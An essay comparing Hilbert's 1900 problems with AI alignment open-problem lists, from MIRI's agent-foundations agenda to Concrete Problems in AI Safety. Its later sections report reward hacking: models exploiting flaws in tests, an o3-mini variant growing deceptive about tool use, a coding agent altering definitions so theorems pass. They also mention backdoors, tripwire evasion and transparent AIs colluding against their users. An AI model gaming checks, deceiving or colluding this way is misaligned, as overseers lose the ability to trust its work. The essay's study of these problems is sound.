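# Hilbert's 1900 problems as a template for open-problem lists in AI alignment

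## What Hilbert's 1900 list asked, and what came of it

AI alignment is the unsolved problem of making artificial intelligence systems pursue what their designers and users intend. Since the early 2010s, people working on it have published lists of open problems to direct other researchers' work. The best-known such list in any science is the set of 23 problems that the German mathematician David Hilbert presented to his colleagues in 1900. Some alignment writers cite it, including Luke Muehlhauser early on, and so does a recent Oxford list on AI risk management. Whether Hilbert's list is a good model depends on what he asked for and how much of later mathematics came about because he asked.

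Hilbert spoke at the Sorbonne in Paris on the morning of 8 August 1900, during the second International Congress of Mathematicians. According to Ivor Grattan-Guinness's *A Sideways Look at Hilbert's Twenty-three Problems of 1900* (2000), he spoke in the section on bibliography and history, not as a plenary lecturer, and had time for only ten problems. The Göttingen Academy of Sciences first published all 23, a German journal reprinted them with three additions in 1901, and an English version followed in 1902. The main reviewing journal of the day listed only 20 because its reviewer missed three when copying out the titles.

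### What Hilbert wanted from a problem

Before listing his problems in *Mathematical Problems*, Hilbert (1900) spent several pages on problems in general. His first criterion was clarity. He cited an old French mathematician's view that a theory is not complete until one can explain it to the first person one meets on the street. Hilbert demanded this even more of a problem, because what is clear attracts people and what is complicated repels them. A problem should also be hard enough to entice, "yet not completely inaccessible, lest it mock at our efforts", and it should lead to further truths.

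Hilbert's favourite illustration was Fermat's Last Theorem, the statement that xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. He called it very special and apparently unimportant. But while trying to prove it, Ernst Kummer introduced ideal numbers, which led to a law that was central to number theory by 1900. Kummer never proved the full theorem, but Hilbert's point was that the attempt had led to important mathematics.

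The same example explains an admission that is awkward in an introduction to a list of recommended problems. Hilbert thought it "difficult and often impossible" to judge a problem's value in advance, because the value depends on what science eventually gains from it. Of his three tests, readers can therefore check only clarity from a problem's statement, and they have to guess at difficulty and fruitfulness.

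Hilbert required that a solution be provably correct in a finite number of steps, from a finite number of exactly formulated hypotheses that belong to the statement of the problem. A problem that meets this requirement has a success criterion, which is an advance statement of what would count as solving it. Hilbert also counted a proof of impossibility as a solution. Mathematicians had settled the ancient problem of squaring the circle by proving it impossible, and in physics the failure to build a perpetual motion machine had led to the law of conservation of energy. He was convinced that every mathematical problem must end in either an answer or a proof that no answer is possible, provided the problem is definite.

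### Four of the 23

The third problem is about the volume of pyramids. Euclid had shown that two triangular pyramids (tetrahedra) with equal bases and equal heights have equal volumes, but his proof needs a limiting argument, in which one slices the solids ever more finely and shows that the discrepancy shrinks to zero. Polygons don't need such an argument, since one can cut any polygon into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into any other polygon of the same area. Hilbert suspected that this fails for solids and asked for a proof. He said it would be enough to find two tetrahedra of equal base and height that nobody can cut into matching pieces, even after adding matching pieces to both.

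His student Max Dehn found such a pair in 1900, before the written lecture appeared, as the Simons Foundation's *Solved, Unsolved and Unsolvable* (2026) notes. Dehn defined a quantity, computed from a solid's edge lengths and the angles at those edges, that stays the same however the solid is cut and reassembled. If two solids of equal volume have different values, neither can be cut up and reassembled into the other. This is the tidiest case on the list, because the question was exact, the criterion for success was explicit, and the answer came within months.

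The tenth problem looks just as exact. A Diophantine equation is a polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients whose solutions must also be whole numbers. For example, x² + y² = 5 has a solution (x = 1, y = 2), while x² + y² = 3 has none. Hilbert asked for a process that would determine, in a finite number of operations, whether any given Diophantine equation has a solution. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich, completing work by Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam and Julia Robinson, proved that no such process exists. Diophantine equations can encode the running of any computer program, so a method that decided whether any given equation has a solution would also decide whether any given program ever stops. Alan Turing had shown in 1936 that no method can do that.

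By Hilbert's own rule, this proof that no recipe exists is a complete solution, but nobody could have given it in 1900. It requires an exact definition of "recipe", which mathematicians didn't have until the 1930s. They could have recognised a working recipe without that definition, so the problem had a clear success criterion only for the answer Hilbert hoped for.

Hilbert's sixth problem was much larger. He wanted mathematicians to do for physics what he had recently done for geometry, and derive each mathematical branch of it from a small set of axioms, starting with probability and mechanics. No single result would complete that task, which makes it a research programme, but it includes some definite tasks. Andrey Kolmogorov supplied axioms for probability in the 1930s. Hilbert also pointed to Ludwig Boltzmann's work and asked for a rigorous derivation of the laws of continuous matter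 from the behaviour of atoms. In 2025 Yu Deng, Zaher Hani and Xiao Ma completed a derivation of the equations of fluids from the laws of colliding particles. Relativity and quantum theory both arrived after Hilbert's lecture, and each added new foundations to work out.

Hilbert's 23rd problem, "Further development of the methods of the calculus of variations", is a call to develop a field and poses no specific question. The calculus of variations is the branch of mathematics concerned with finding the curve or function that makes some quantity as small as possible, such as the track on which a marble reaches the bottom soonest. Hilbert thought people undervalued the subject, partly because it lacked good textbooks, and he wanted to encourage work on it. He told his readers that up to this point he had generally kept to problems "as definite and special as possible", because these attract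 people most and often have the most lasting influence.

### Careless or deliberately vague?

Grattan-Guinness argues that Hilbert had not thought hard about what a problem is, and listed questions that have answers alongside research programmes, examinations of foundations and requests for algorithms. He objects that the 23rd problem asks for the further development of the calculus of variations, when one could request the same for every branch of mathematics. He has the same doubt about the second problem (the consistency of arithmetic), the sixth, and the fifteenth (a rigorous basis for a method of counting geometrical figures). The criticism seems too strong for the 23rd, where Hilbert himself said he was moving from definite problems to a general one. It applies better to the sixth, which Hilbert placed among the definite problems without such a warning.

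Jeremy Gray, another historian of mathematics, takes a kinder view in the Simons Foundation's *Hilbert’s 23 Problems at ICM 2026* (2026), though he was not answering Grattan-Guinness directly. As "Hilbert's lawyer", he would plead that the problems are "vague for a purpose". Their loose wording gave later mathematicians room to interpret them. By contrast, the Clay Mathematics Institute had to word its seven Millennium Problems, published in 2000 with a million-dollar prize for each, so tightly that nobody could dispute what counts as a solution.

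That defence works for some of the problems. If Hilbert had stated the sixth more narrowly, in terms of the physics of 1900, it might have been obsolete within a decade. The defence is weaker for the fourth, on geometries in which the straight line is the shortest path. Mathematicians now consider that problem too vague to have a clear resolution, though it prompted some work. Hilbert evidently thought some problems were too vague to include. Alan Coley reports in *Open problems in mathematical physics* (2017) that a 24th problem, on what makes a proof simple, was dropped from the list because it was too vague for anyone ever to call it solved. According to the Simons Foundation, outright mistakes in Hilbert's statement of the twelfth problem probably delayed work on it, although the problem also gave rise to a whole branch of number theory.

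Mathematicians sometimes accepted wrong answers even when a problem was worded exactly. In his 21st problem, Hilbert asked for a proof that differential equations of a certain kind always exist. Josip Plemelj published a supposed proof in 1908, and mathematicians accepted it until Andrei Bolibrukh found a counterexample in 1990.

In June 2026, the foundation counted seven of the 23 problems as resolved without qualification, five as resolved only in some cases, three as unresolved and one as too vague. It classed the remaining seven as "it's complicated".

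### Did the list steer mathematics?

Coley credits the eleventh and sixteenth problems with giving rise to two flourishing subdisciplines, the study of quadratic forms and the study of real algebraic curves. Such claims are common but hard to test, because the same history would result if Hilbert had just been good at predicting where mathematics was already going. It would also look much the same if his reputation, and that of his university at Göttingen, had led people to notice and label work that others would have done anyway.

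Hilbert's talk drew little response and does not account for whatever influence the list had. The congress had expected 1,000 people, but about 250 attended, and one of them, Charlotte Angas Scott, described the discussion after the talk as "desultory". The only comments came from Giuseppe Peano, who said that colleagues of his had more or less solved the second problem already, and Rudolf Mehmke, who made a point about numerical methods. Two weeks later, Hilbert wrote to his friend Adolf Hurwitz about the congress without mentioning the lecture. The printed version was better received, and the organisers put a French translation among the plenary lectures in the proceedings.

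The list's omissions are evidence against a strong claim that it steered mathematics. Grattan-Guinness notes that it left out matrix theory, mathematical statistics and mathematical logic, but excuses Hilbert because none of the three was yet an established part of mathematics in 1900. He finds the absence of functional analysis (roughly, the treatment of whole collections of functions as geometrical spaces) more surprising, because its ideas were already circulating. Hilbert himself was heavily involved in that area within a few years. All four fields became large without being on the list, and some later helped to solve problems that were on it. This doesn't settle whether the fields Hilbert did endorse would have grown more slowly without his endorsement.

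Grattan-Guinness points out that Henri Poincaré, the other dominant mathematician of the time, never explicitly took up any of the 23 problems and left them out of his own 1908 survey of the future of mathematics. Yet the Simons Foundation credits theorems of 1907 by Poincaré and Paul Koebe with resolving the 22nd problem in one setting. These accounts can both be right, because the 22nd problem started from Poincaré's earlier work, and Hilbert acknowledged that Poincaré had formulated the question. A tally of solved Hilbert problems would count this as a success for the list, even though Poincaré had returned to his own unfinished work.

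Hilbert was rather bad at predicting the answers to his problems. He was sure that a direct proof of the consistency of arithmetic must be possible, but Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that the usual axioms of arithmetic cannot prove their own consistency. Hilbert asked for an algorithm in the tenth problem, a proof of finiteness in the fourteenth and a proof of existence in the 21st, and in each case the answer turned out to be negative. His choice of questions has held up far better, though some choices required no foresight. The Riemann hypothesis, for example, was already 41 years old, and Hilbert introduced it by describing recent progress around it.

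In *Les autres de l'un* (2012), the historian Catherine Goldstein puts number theory at 3 to 4 per cent of the mathematics articles published around 1900, but at a third of Hilbert's problems. Personal taste could explain the difference, because number theory was one of Hilbert's two main specialities. Foresight could too, since Goldstein adds that the subject's links with analysis, algebra and geometry had by then given it an importance well beyond its size. Her figure describes only the starting point, so to tell whether the list steered later research or predicted it, one would have to follow the listed topics after 1900 and compare them with similar topics that Hilbert left out.

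The evidence for prestige is testimony, but it is fairly consistent. "So, it's not just the problems, it's the place and the person," Gray told the Simons Foundation. Hermann Weyl, a student of Hilbert's, spoke of an "honors class" that mathematicians entered by solving one of the problems. Otto Blumenthal, another student, judged that few of the problems came from the general state of mathematics or from other people's research. The list most likely raised the reward for working on certain questions, many of which Hilbert already cared about. That would have steered research modestly, and not necessarily for the better. Grattan-Guinness suspects that the list's glamour distorted priorities, though he offers this as a possibility and has no measurement to support it.

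### A solved problem that nobody yet understands

The eighth problem includes the Riemann hypothesis, long the most famous open question in mathematics. It concerns the zeta function, which is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … for large enough s. Mathematicians extend this function to nearly all complex numbers s. The hypothesis states that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, every s at which the function equals zero has real part ½. The positions of these zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. If the hypothesis holds, the standard estimate for the number of primes below x is never off by much more than the square root of x.

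On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof. *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026) quotes his statement that he found it "working with Claude", the company's language model. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that he released 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument, rather than a conventional paper. That is probably more Lean code than people have ever written.

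The checking took about a day. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, recorded that all 175,187 modules compiled without error and that one independently written checker accepted the full proof in under half an hour. On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified the result. They had isolated the statement of the hypothesis in a separate file and used two tools to confirm that Alpöge's theorem was exactly that statement. Hilbert's eighth problem is broader than the Riemann Hypothesis. It also includes Goldbach's conjecture, the question of whether infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, and the extension of the theory to other number systems.

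The proof meets Hilbert's requirement for a solution almost as literally as possible, since it proceeds in finitely many steps from exactly stated hypotheses. It fits less well with his view that the rigorous method is generally also the simpler and easier to grasp. According to Romero's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (2026), Alpöge's attempt at a version for human readers ran past 250,000 pages, and Alpöge himself called it unreadable. It is not yet known whether the proof will serve as a guide to further truths. The Lean and Mathlib communities ended their certificate by saying they looked forward to the work of explaining the proof's ideas.

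Ten weeks earlier, after a run of other AI results, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, had objected to this use of famous problems. They included Deng, who worked on the sixth problem. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, Terence Tao and the other signatories (2026) accept that AI can now solve major open problems, but they object that a solution was only ever "a tool and proxy" for understanding. Solving a famous problem used to be a sure sign that somebody had a new idea, which other mathematicians would then spend years discussing and simplifying until it was fit for a textbook. When companies use such problems as a benchmark, a fixed test for scoring AI systems, the solution can arrive without a new idea or the years of discussion that would follow.

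Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that what counts as understanding has always changed. The classification of the finite simple groups already runs to thousands of pages, more than any individual can fully absorb, and he does not necessarily see it as a fault if an AI proof takes a whole community of mathematicians to interpret. This is a fair point about the long run, but it assumes that enough mathematicians will take on the work. Sanderson (2026), who makes explanatory films about mathematics, accepts the medallists' diagnosis and asks what should replace the broken proxy. He proposes giving what he calls motivated explanations as much academic credit as new proofs have earned in the past.

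A problem can keep teaching people after it has been solved, provided they still have a reason to try it themselves. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (2026), the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers recalls trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem at about the age of 11, beginning with cubes. He did not know that Leonhard Euler had proved that case more than 200 years earlier. He wrote down the differences between successive cubes (7, 19, 37), then the differences between those (12, 18), and found that repeating this for nth powers always leads to a constant, n factorial. He made no progress on Fermat but learned a lot.

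The philosopher William MacAskill proposed a similar list for ethics to give people reasons to try its problems. He argued that Hilbert's list heavily influenced twentieth-century mathematics because anyone who worked on one of its problems was doing respectable mathematics. Moral philosophy had nothing comparable, he thought, so graduate students chose thesis topics from their old coursework or from whatever was in fashion. His questions ranged from the choice of a career to the value of future people, and he picked them for how much an answer would change the way the world is run, a criterion Hilbert did not use. The claim about respectability fits what Weyl and Gray describe, but in 1900 much of that respectability came from Hilbert and from Göttingen, so a new list needs another source for it.

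## Agent-foundations lists and the attempt to state alignment as mathematics

Luke Muehlhauser proposed a list of open problems for AI in July 2011. He had joined the Singularity Institute, a small non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), as an intern that April. Muehlhauser (2011) opens *Open Problems* with the example of Henri Poincaré, whose book had identified three unsolved problems in physics that Albert Einstein tackled in 1905. He also mentions Hilbert's 23 problems and says that mathematicians solved about half of them during the twentieth century. Muehlhauser complained that even people capable of working on "Friendly AI", an older name for roughly what is now called alignment, often had no clear picture of its open problems. He wanted somebody to define each problem fairly precisely, discuss how it interacts with the others, point readers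 to existing research and suggest directions for more.

One commenter asked whether answering the listed questions would let someone build a Friendly AI. If so, the commenter found it odd to publish them, since the Manhattan Project would never have published the equivalent list for a nuclear bomb. Muehlhauser replied that he hoped not to publish problem definitions that increased the risk, and said he had no more substantive answer yet. A year later, in *Proposal for “Open Problems in Friendly AI”* (2012), he wrote that much of the research agenda should stay secret, for the same reasons that the DNA of a synthetic supervirus should. Hilbert never had to weigh this risk when publishing his problems. Secrecy also weakens a list, because outsiders can't judge whether the published problems are the important ones.

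Another commenter asked whether the list would presuppose one approach. The commenter's examples were copying human minds into computers and leaving the remaining questions to the copies, programming an AI with the methods people use to solve philosophical problems, and solving those problems first and writing the answers into the code. Each approach has its own open problems. Muehlhauser promised to say which problems mattered for which approach, but nobody knew which approach would be used. The objection has held up, since the most capable AI systems came from training large neural networks, which was not among the examples.

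The 2012 proposal gave the main role to Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's co-founder, because nobody knew the problems better. He would spend a month writing them up as blog posts, and a team would then turn the posts into an academic document. A commenter complained that the implied comparison of Yudkowsky with Poincaré and Hilbert "gives a bad arrogance vibe".

### From blog posts to an agenda

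Yudkowsky published two instalments of "Open Problems in Friendly AI" in 2013. *New report* announced a paper on whether an AI's self-improvement would speed up or stall, a topic he had first planned as a whole series of these problems. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* introduced a more mathematical problem. Suppose an AI will build a successor only if it can prove that the successor is safe. If the successor also acts on proofs, the first AI has to trust that whatever the successor proves is true. But Gödel's work implies that a sufficiently strong, consistent proof system can't prove that everything it proves is true. In the simplest version, an agent can therefore approve only successors that reason with a weaker system than its own. Yudkowsky and his co-author Marcello Herreshoff found partial solutions in pure logic and left open the case of agents that reason with probabilities.

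Yudkowsky admitted that this was very far from how a realistic AI would work. He argued that someone who can't describe how to play perfect chess with unlimited computing power doesn't understand the game well enough to write a practical chess program. A critic in the comments thought there might be 10 billion equally plausible models of AI, so work on any one of them would almost certainly be irrelevant. The critic said one might as well model a self-improving AI as the Chinese economy. Yudkowsky answered that a paper on an economy that builds another economy with the same underlying prices would interest him too, because a first formalism lets people say exactly what it fails to do. That is a good reason to write some formalism down, but it doesn't answer the critic's main point that other uses of the institute's time looked more valuable.

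Another critic of *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* expected ordinary AI research to solve most of the institute's problems as a side effect, because they were prerequisites for any sort of AI. This was wrong about at least the obstacle to self-trust, since very capable AI has arrived without a general solution to it. It is still unclear whether safe AI needs one.

The lists were meant partly for recruitment. In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Yudkowsky said he had never had much hope of handing finished results to some random AI project 30 years later. He answered "I guess so" when asked whether MIRI was trying both to do useful work and to attract the right community.

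The next year, the institute set out its programme more fully in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), which listed 14 technical problems and one philosophical one. Soares and Fallenstein chose problems that people could make progress on immediately, that few others were studying, that would help to align AI in particular, and that people could not safely delegate to AI. For example, an AI with reasons to deceive its programmers would be a poor choice for working out how to prevent such deception. Neither this agenda nor Yudkowsky's two posts mention Hilbert.

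Many of the 14 problems call for a definition. One begins "What, formally, is the induction problem" and concerns an agent that is part of its own environment. Standard theories of learning put the agent outside the world, and nobody knew how to state the task formally for an agent inside it. *Embedded Agency* (2018), by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, is an informal survey of obstacles related to this difficulty. It covers how such an agent should make decisions, model a world bigger than itself, trust its successors and keep its own parts from working against it. The survey works well as a guide to a confusing subject, but it gives a newcomer fewer tasks to finish than the labelled problems of 2014.

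### How likely is an unproved theorem?

Ordinary probability theory lets people be unsure about facts but assumes they know every logical consequence of their beliefs. Soares and Fallenstein illustrate the problem with a box containing a machine that drops a ball out of one of two chutes. Someone who doesn't know which machine is inside can reasonably give each chute a probability. If they have the full blueprint but no time to work through it, they may be just as unsure, yet the standard theory requires them to know the answer. Mathematicians face the same problem when they bet on an unproved conjecture, as does a program that has to predict what another program will do.

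In their agenda, Soares and Fallenstein asked how a reasoner with limited time could approximate a probability distribution over complete, consistent theories of mathematics, and what probabilities it should start from. Marcus Hutter and colleagues had defined an attractive starting point in 2013, but Will Sawin and Demski showed the same year that no computation could approximate it. Soares and Fallenstein conceded that it was not yet clear which properties were desirable or which were possible, so their problem had no success criterion, whereas Hilbert's tenth problem had one for the answer he hoped for.

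Garrabrant and four colleagues supplied a criterion in *Logical Induction* (2016) and proved that an algorithm can meet it. Each day the reasoner sets a price for every arithmetical sentence, as if it were a stock that pays a dollar if true and nothing if false, while a slow process of deduction proves more theorems. The prices meet the criterion if no reasonably fast trading program can make unlimited profit from them while risking only a limited amount.

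That condition implies that the prices of a conjecture and its negation must come to add up to a dollar. If the reasoner kept pricing each at 40 cents, a trader could buy one share of each for 80 cents, hold a pair worth a dollar whichever is true, and make unlimited profit by repeating the trade forever. Similar arguments show that the prices reflect patterns before any proof arrives. If distant digits of π are as hard to predict as they look, the reasoner ends up giving a probability of about 10 per cent to the claim that a particular one is a 7.

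The main guarantees hold only in the long run. The theorem gives no useful limit on how long the reasoner takes to assign a sensible probability to a particular sentence, and the algorithm in the proof is far too slow to use. The agenda's questions about decisions also remained open. To choose well, an agent needs to know what would happen if it took an action that it won't take, and accurate probabilities for true statements don't provide that.

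This was a clear success as mathematics, but its value for alignment was harder to judge. In 2017 the foundation Open Philanthropy gave the institute a much larger grant than before, partly because a respected machine-learning researcher had reviewed the logical-induction work very favourably. Even so, the foundation said it remained sceptical of the institute's research, on balance, because of its technical advisers' views. In 2024 the institute parted with its agent-foundations team because Soares and Yudkowsky had become pessimistic that such work would produce significant results in time. They were comparing the pace of the work with the pace of AI development, so their decision is weaker evidence about whether the questions were the right ones.

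### A problem that someone can start this afternoon

*Math for AI Safety* (Levine 2026) takes up some of the same questions in a form better suited to working mathematicians. Lionel Levine, a mathematician, sorts his problems by field so that specialists can find their own, and keeps a growing repository of further problems online. He does not cite Hilbert. Six of the eight numbered problems are about neural networks, which reflects the field's turn to machine learning, but the first, MAIS-01, belongs to the older tradition.

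In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. In one version, the players are programs that can read each other's code. One such program, FairBot, cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. Two FairBots seem unable to cooperate, because each must first prove that the other will.

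In fact the two FairBots cooperate, because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem. By this theorem, any proof system that can prove the statement "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P. Let P be the sentence "both FairBots cooperate". If P is provable, each FairBot will eventually find a proof that the other cooperates, and so cooperate itself, which makes P true. The proof system can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove P, and both FairBots cooperate. The "Löbian obstacle" that stopped Yudkowsky's agents from trusting their successors is named after the same theorem.

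This FairBot may search forever, so a practical version needs a limit. Andrew Critch's FairBot, published in 2019, searches only proofs of up to k symbols, and two copies cooperate once k is large enough. MAIS-01 is the problem of finding how large k must be. The general version is to find how many symbols the shortest proof of the conclusion of Löb's theorem might need if a system proves the premise in k symbols. A full solution would determine the least possible overhead for a given proof system. Levine also names a more modest target, a polynomial upper bound with explicit constants for one standard system. As a computational starting point, he suggests writing two simple agents that search for proofs in a weak system and tabulating the smallest k at which they cooperate.

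MAIS-01 is far clearer than anything in the 2014 agenda. A solver would know when they had finished, and the first calculation needs no new theory. It is less obvious how much an answer would help with alignment. FairBot is a short program that one can prove things about, but nobody can yet prove much about what a large language model will do. Levine himself warns that AI systems that are transparent to each other might use that transparency to collude against the people they work for.

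AI also helped write the problems. In July 2026 Anthropic's model Fable produced about 200 pages of them in one night. Levine then used OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol to check whether each problem was still open, well posed and plausibly relevant to AI safety, and started the repository with those that passed. While checking what became MAIS-01, Sol found a gap in Critch's published proof. Critch corrected the theorem's hypothesis, and researchers have since proved a version of the theorem in Lean.

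### Exact statements about the wrong thing

In 2026 Gunnar Zarncke surveyed the open problems of alignment and tried to reduce each one to a proposition that is either true or false. With Fable's help, he wrote these propositions in Lean as assumptions for researchers to examine. He also formalised several existing ideas, including debate, a proposal in which two AI systems argue over a claim before a judge.

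One of Zarncke's theorems was meant to show that a single error by the judge can make a false claim win. A reader who went through the code objected that the proof only gives one example in which both the judge and the verdict are wrong. Another theorem, whose name suggested a result about truth in debate and the correction of judges, amounted to trivial inequalities between whole numbers. Zarncke largely agreed. He accepted that the first theorem was trivial, though he thought it still refuted the claim that debate certifies the truth even when the judge is wrong, and he called the second theorem's name misleading.

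Lean had correctly confirmed that both theorems followed from the definitions, but it cannot confirm that a variable with "judge" in its name has anything to do with judges. For the Riemann hypothesis, volunteers could rule out this kind of mismatch by inspecting a short statement whose terms mathematicians had long agreed on. Alignment has no agreed definition of an AI system's values, or of what it means for people to be able to correct the system. Manifund's funding proposal *Formalizing mathematical AI safety research in Lean* points out that robust tools exist for checking proofs but not for checking statements. Its author had already seen the programming agent Claude Code occasionally change a definition to make a theorem easier to prove.

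### When proofs become cheap

The post *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* says that academics see daily news of amateurs who ask GPT to prove a theorem that would once have made a career, and who get the proof. If somebody manages to state an alignment question as an exact conjecture, it is therefore much more likely to be answered quickly than it was in 2014. The Manifund proposal suggests taking advantage of this by formalising conjectures about AI safety now and using a lot of AI computing time to work on them later.

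This partly answers the worry that led Soares and Fallenstein to keep certain problems for humans. If an independent checker accepts a proof, people can rely on it even if they don't trust the AI that found it. But they still have to trust the statement it proves. Soares and Fallenstein had already warned in the 2014 agenda against delegating a crucial task before anyone understands exactly what the task is.

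Much alignment research is harder to check than a proof. *FrontierMath Erdos*, a benchmark of unsolved problems, has no known answers to grade against, so it states each conjecture in Lean and accepts only formal proofs. This method cannot grade an attempt to define the task facing an agent that is part of its own world. Proving hard theorems and finding good definitions may well be separate abilities, in which case progress in proving theorems is only weak evidence of progress in finding definitions.

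The essay *Hilbert's Power* (2025) argues that as AI automates proofs, mathematicians will spend more time deciding what to prove. It argues that Hilbert's real gifts were his taste in problems and the charisma to get colleagues to work on them, and that people will need those gifts to choose goals for increasingly powerful AI. The history of logical uncertainty supports the emphasis on choosing what to prove. Researchers took years to find a definition worth proving things about, and the definition was at least as important as the proof.

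Levine's 200 pages count against a simple version of the argument, because stating problems in bulk is evidently no longer hard. Choosing the ones that matter is probably still hard, though Levine also delegated some of that to Sol and does not report how reliable Sol's judgements of relevance are. Charisma may also matter less than it did in 1900, because an AI system needs computing time to attempt a problem but does not need to be persuaded that the work is respectable.

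Meanwhile, human mathematicians have become easier to recruit. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *This may be the first academic profession to see its work taken* (2026) reports that leading mathematicians met at OpenAI's offices in August 2026 to discuss what would be left for them to do. *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* describes colleagues who reacted to warnings about AI with disbelief a year earlier and now also ask, "So what should I do now?", a question to which its author had no good answer.

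## Concrete Problems in AI Safety (2016) and Unsolved Problems in ML Safety (2021)

In June 2016, six researchers at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), a list of problems for people who build neural networks. They set aside the debate about superintelligence, which they thought often became too speculative, and looked for problems that researchers could start experimenting on immediately. Five years later, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini et al., 2021) revised and extended the list for a field that by then had large language models. Two of its four authors, John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt, had also worked on the first list.

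Neither paper compares itself with Hilbert's list. His name appears only once in the two papers, where the 2016 paper mentions "reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces", a statistical tool.

### A robot that cleans offices

Amodei and colleagues define an accident as a case where a designer had a task in mind but the resulting system did something harmful and unexpected. They sort accidents by what went wrong and illustrate them with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

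Sometimes the designer gives the robot the wrong objective. If it earns reward only for cleaning, it may knock over a vase because that is quicker than going round it. This is a negative side effect, and it is hard to prevent because nobody can list in advance everything the robot might damage. Reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing the intended task, also comes from a wrong objective. A robot that earns reward for seeing no mess can close its eyes, and one that earns reward for cleaning up can make more mess to clean.

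In other cases the designer can recognise good work but can't practically check it often. The robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep lost phones, but it can't ask the staff about every object. Concrete Problems in AI Safety calls this problem scalable oversight.

Learning can go wrong even with the right objective. Safe exploration means trying things out without doing something disastrous, such as putting a wet mop in an electrical socket. Robustness to distributional shift means coping with situations that differ from training. For example, a robot that has never seen a pet might try to wash one with soap.

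*Concrete Problems* suggested experiments for each problem. For side effects, an agent would push a block through a room of vases, whose positions changed every time, to test whether it learned to avoid them without being told to. For oversight, an agent would see its reward in only 10 per cent of episodes, to test whether it could learn nearly as fast as if it saw the reward in all of them. For exploration, the paper proposed a set of toy worlds with varied dangers that a clever agent could foresee. For distributional shift, it proposed a speech recogniser that detects when it has probably misheard a noisy or accented speaker, and is no worse on clear speech.

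The five problems have no success criterion, though most of these experiments do. Building an agent that avoids every vase in a toy room does not solve the general problem of side effects. The five are research programmes that include some definite tasks, much like Hilbert's sixth problem.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* suggested, under scalable oversight, training a model to predict the reward so that a few expensive human judgements could guide a lot of learning. This is now standard practice in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which companies use to train chatbots. Safe exploration is probably less pressing for a chatbot, which learns mostly from text, than for the robots the paper discusses.

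### What the 2021 list added

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks et al., 2021) groups 12 problems into four areas. Robustness means withstanding rare events and deliberate attacks. A self-driving car, for example, has to recognise a stop sign that is partly hidden and ignore one printed on a shirt. Monitoring means finding out what a model is doing, for example by flagging unusual inputs or looking for hidden functions. Somebody could plant a backdoor in a face-recognition system so that it admits anyone wearing a particular piece of jewellery.

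"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" defines alignment as getting models to represent human values that are hard to measure, such as wellbeing, and to pursue them safely. It calls reward hacking "proxy gaming" and puts side effects under "unintended consequences". Systemic safety concerns an AI system's surroundings. Here the paper suggests using machine learning to defend computers against attack and to give better forecasts to the people who would have to make decisions in a crisis.

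The 2016 list was about accidents, so the main additions in "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" are people who intend harm, the institutions around AI, and abilities that nobody planned. For example, GPT-3 learned some arithmetic as it was scaled up, although nobody had set out to teach it any. "Unsolved Problems" also rates each problem for importance, neglect and tractability, but describes the ratings as a rough sketch. Hilbert thought it was often impossible to judge a problem's value in advance.

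The proposals in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* have aged unevenly. The paper suggested that AI systems might start on moral philosophy by trying to score highly in the philosophy olympiad, as others were then trying to do in the mathematics olympiad. In mathematics, AI has since gone from olympiad problems to the Riemann hypothesis, but moral philosophy has no equivalent of the proof checker Lean for checking arguments.

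### Reward hacking leaves the toy world

Reward hacking was already familiar in 2016. Amodei and colleagues mention an evolutionary algorithm that was supposed to produce a circuit that keeps time but instead produced a radio that picked up regular signals from a nearby computer. They argued that such cases have general causes, which researchers could study instead of blaming each designer. One cause is Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for the amount of bleach it uses can pour bleach down the drain. Amodei and colleagues expected reward hacking to become more common as agents and their environments grew more complex.

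Early demonstrations took place in games and toy worlds. In 2011, Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau described a "delusion box", which lets an agent distort its own perceptions so that it appears to be succeeding. The 2016 list proposed more realistic versions. The best-known example is a boat-racing agent that got a high score without finishing the race, by going the wrong way, catching fire and hitting other boats. Hendrycks (2021) used this example in *Unsolved ML safety problems* to explain proxy gaming to a wider audience.

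By 2025, companies were using reinforcement learning to train their best models on programming problems. A model that finds a flaw in the automatic test can pass without writing a program that works. This is called reward hacking, and *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes it as a critical failure mode of frontier systems. The paper compares a version of OpenAI's o3-mini that learned to reward hack with one that did not. During training, the hacking model became more deceptive about its use of tools, while the other became less so. The result is limited because every model scored 0 per cent on the main test for misalignment.

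Reward hacking persists, according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), because training has to reduce everything people want to a single score or a pass-or-fail check, and models can now reason about how that check works. The 2016 paper had suggested planting weaknesses as "trip wires" to catch a cheating agent, but warned that a capable enough agent might recognize them. Reward hacking is still an open problem, and it matters far more to companies than it did in 2016.

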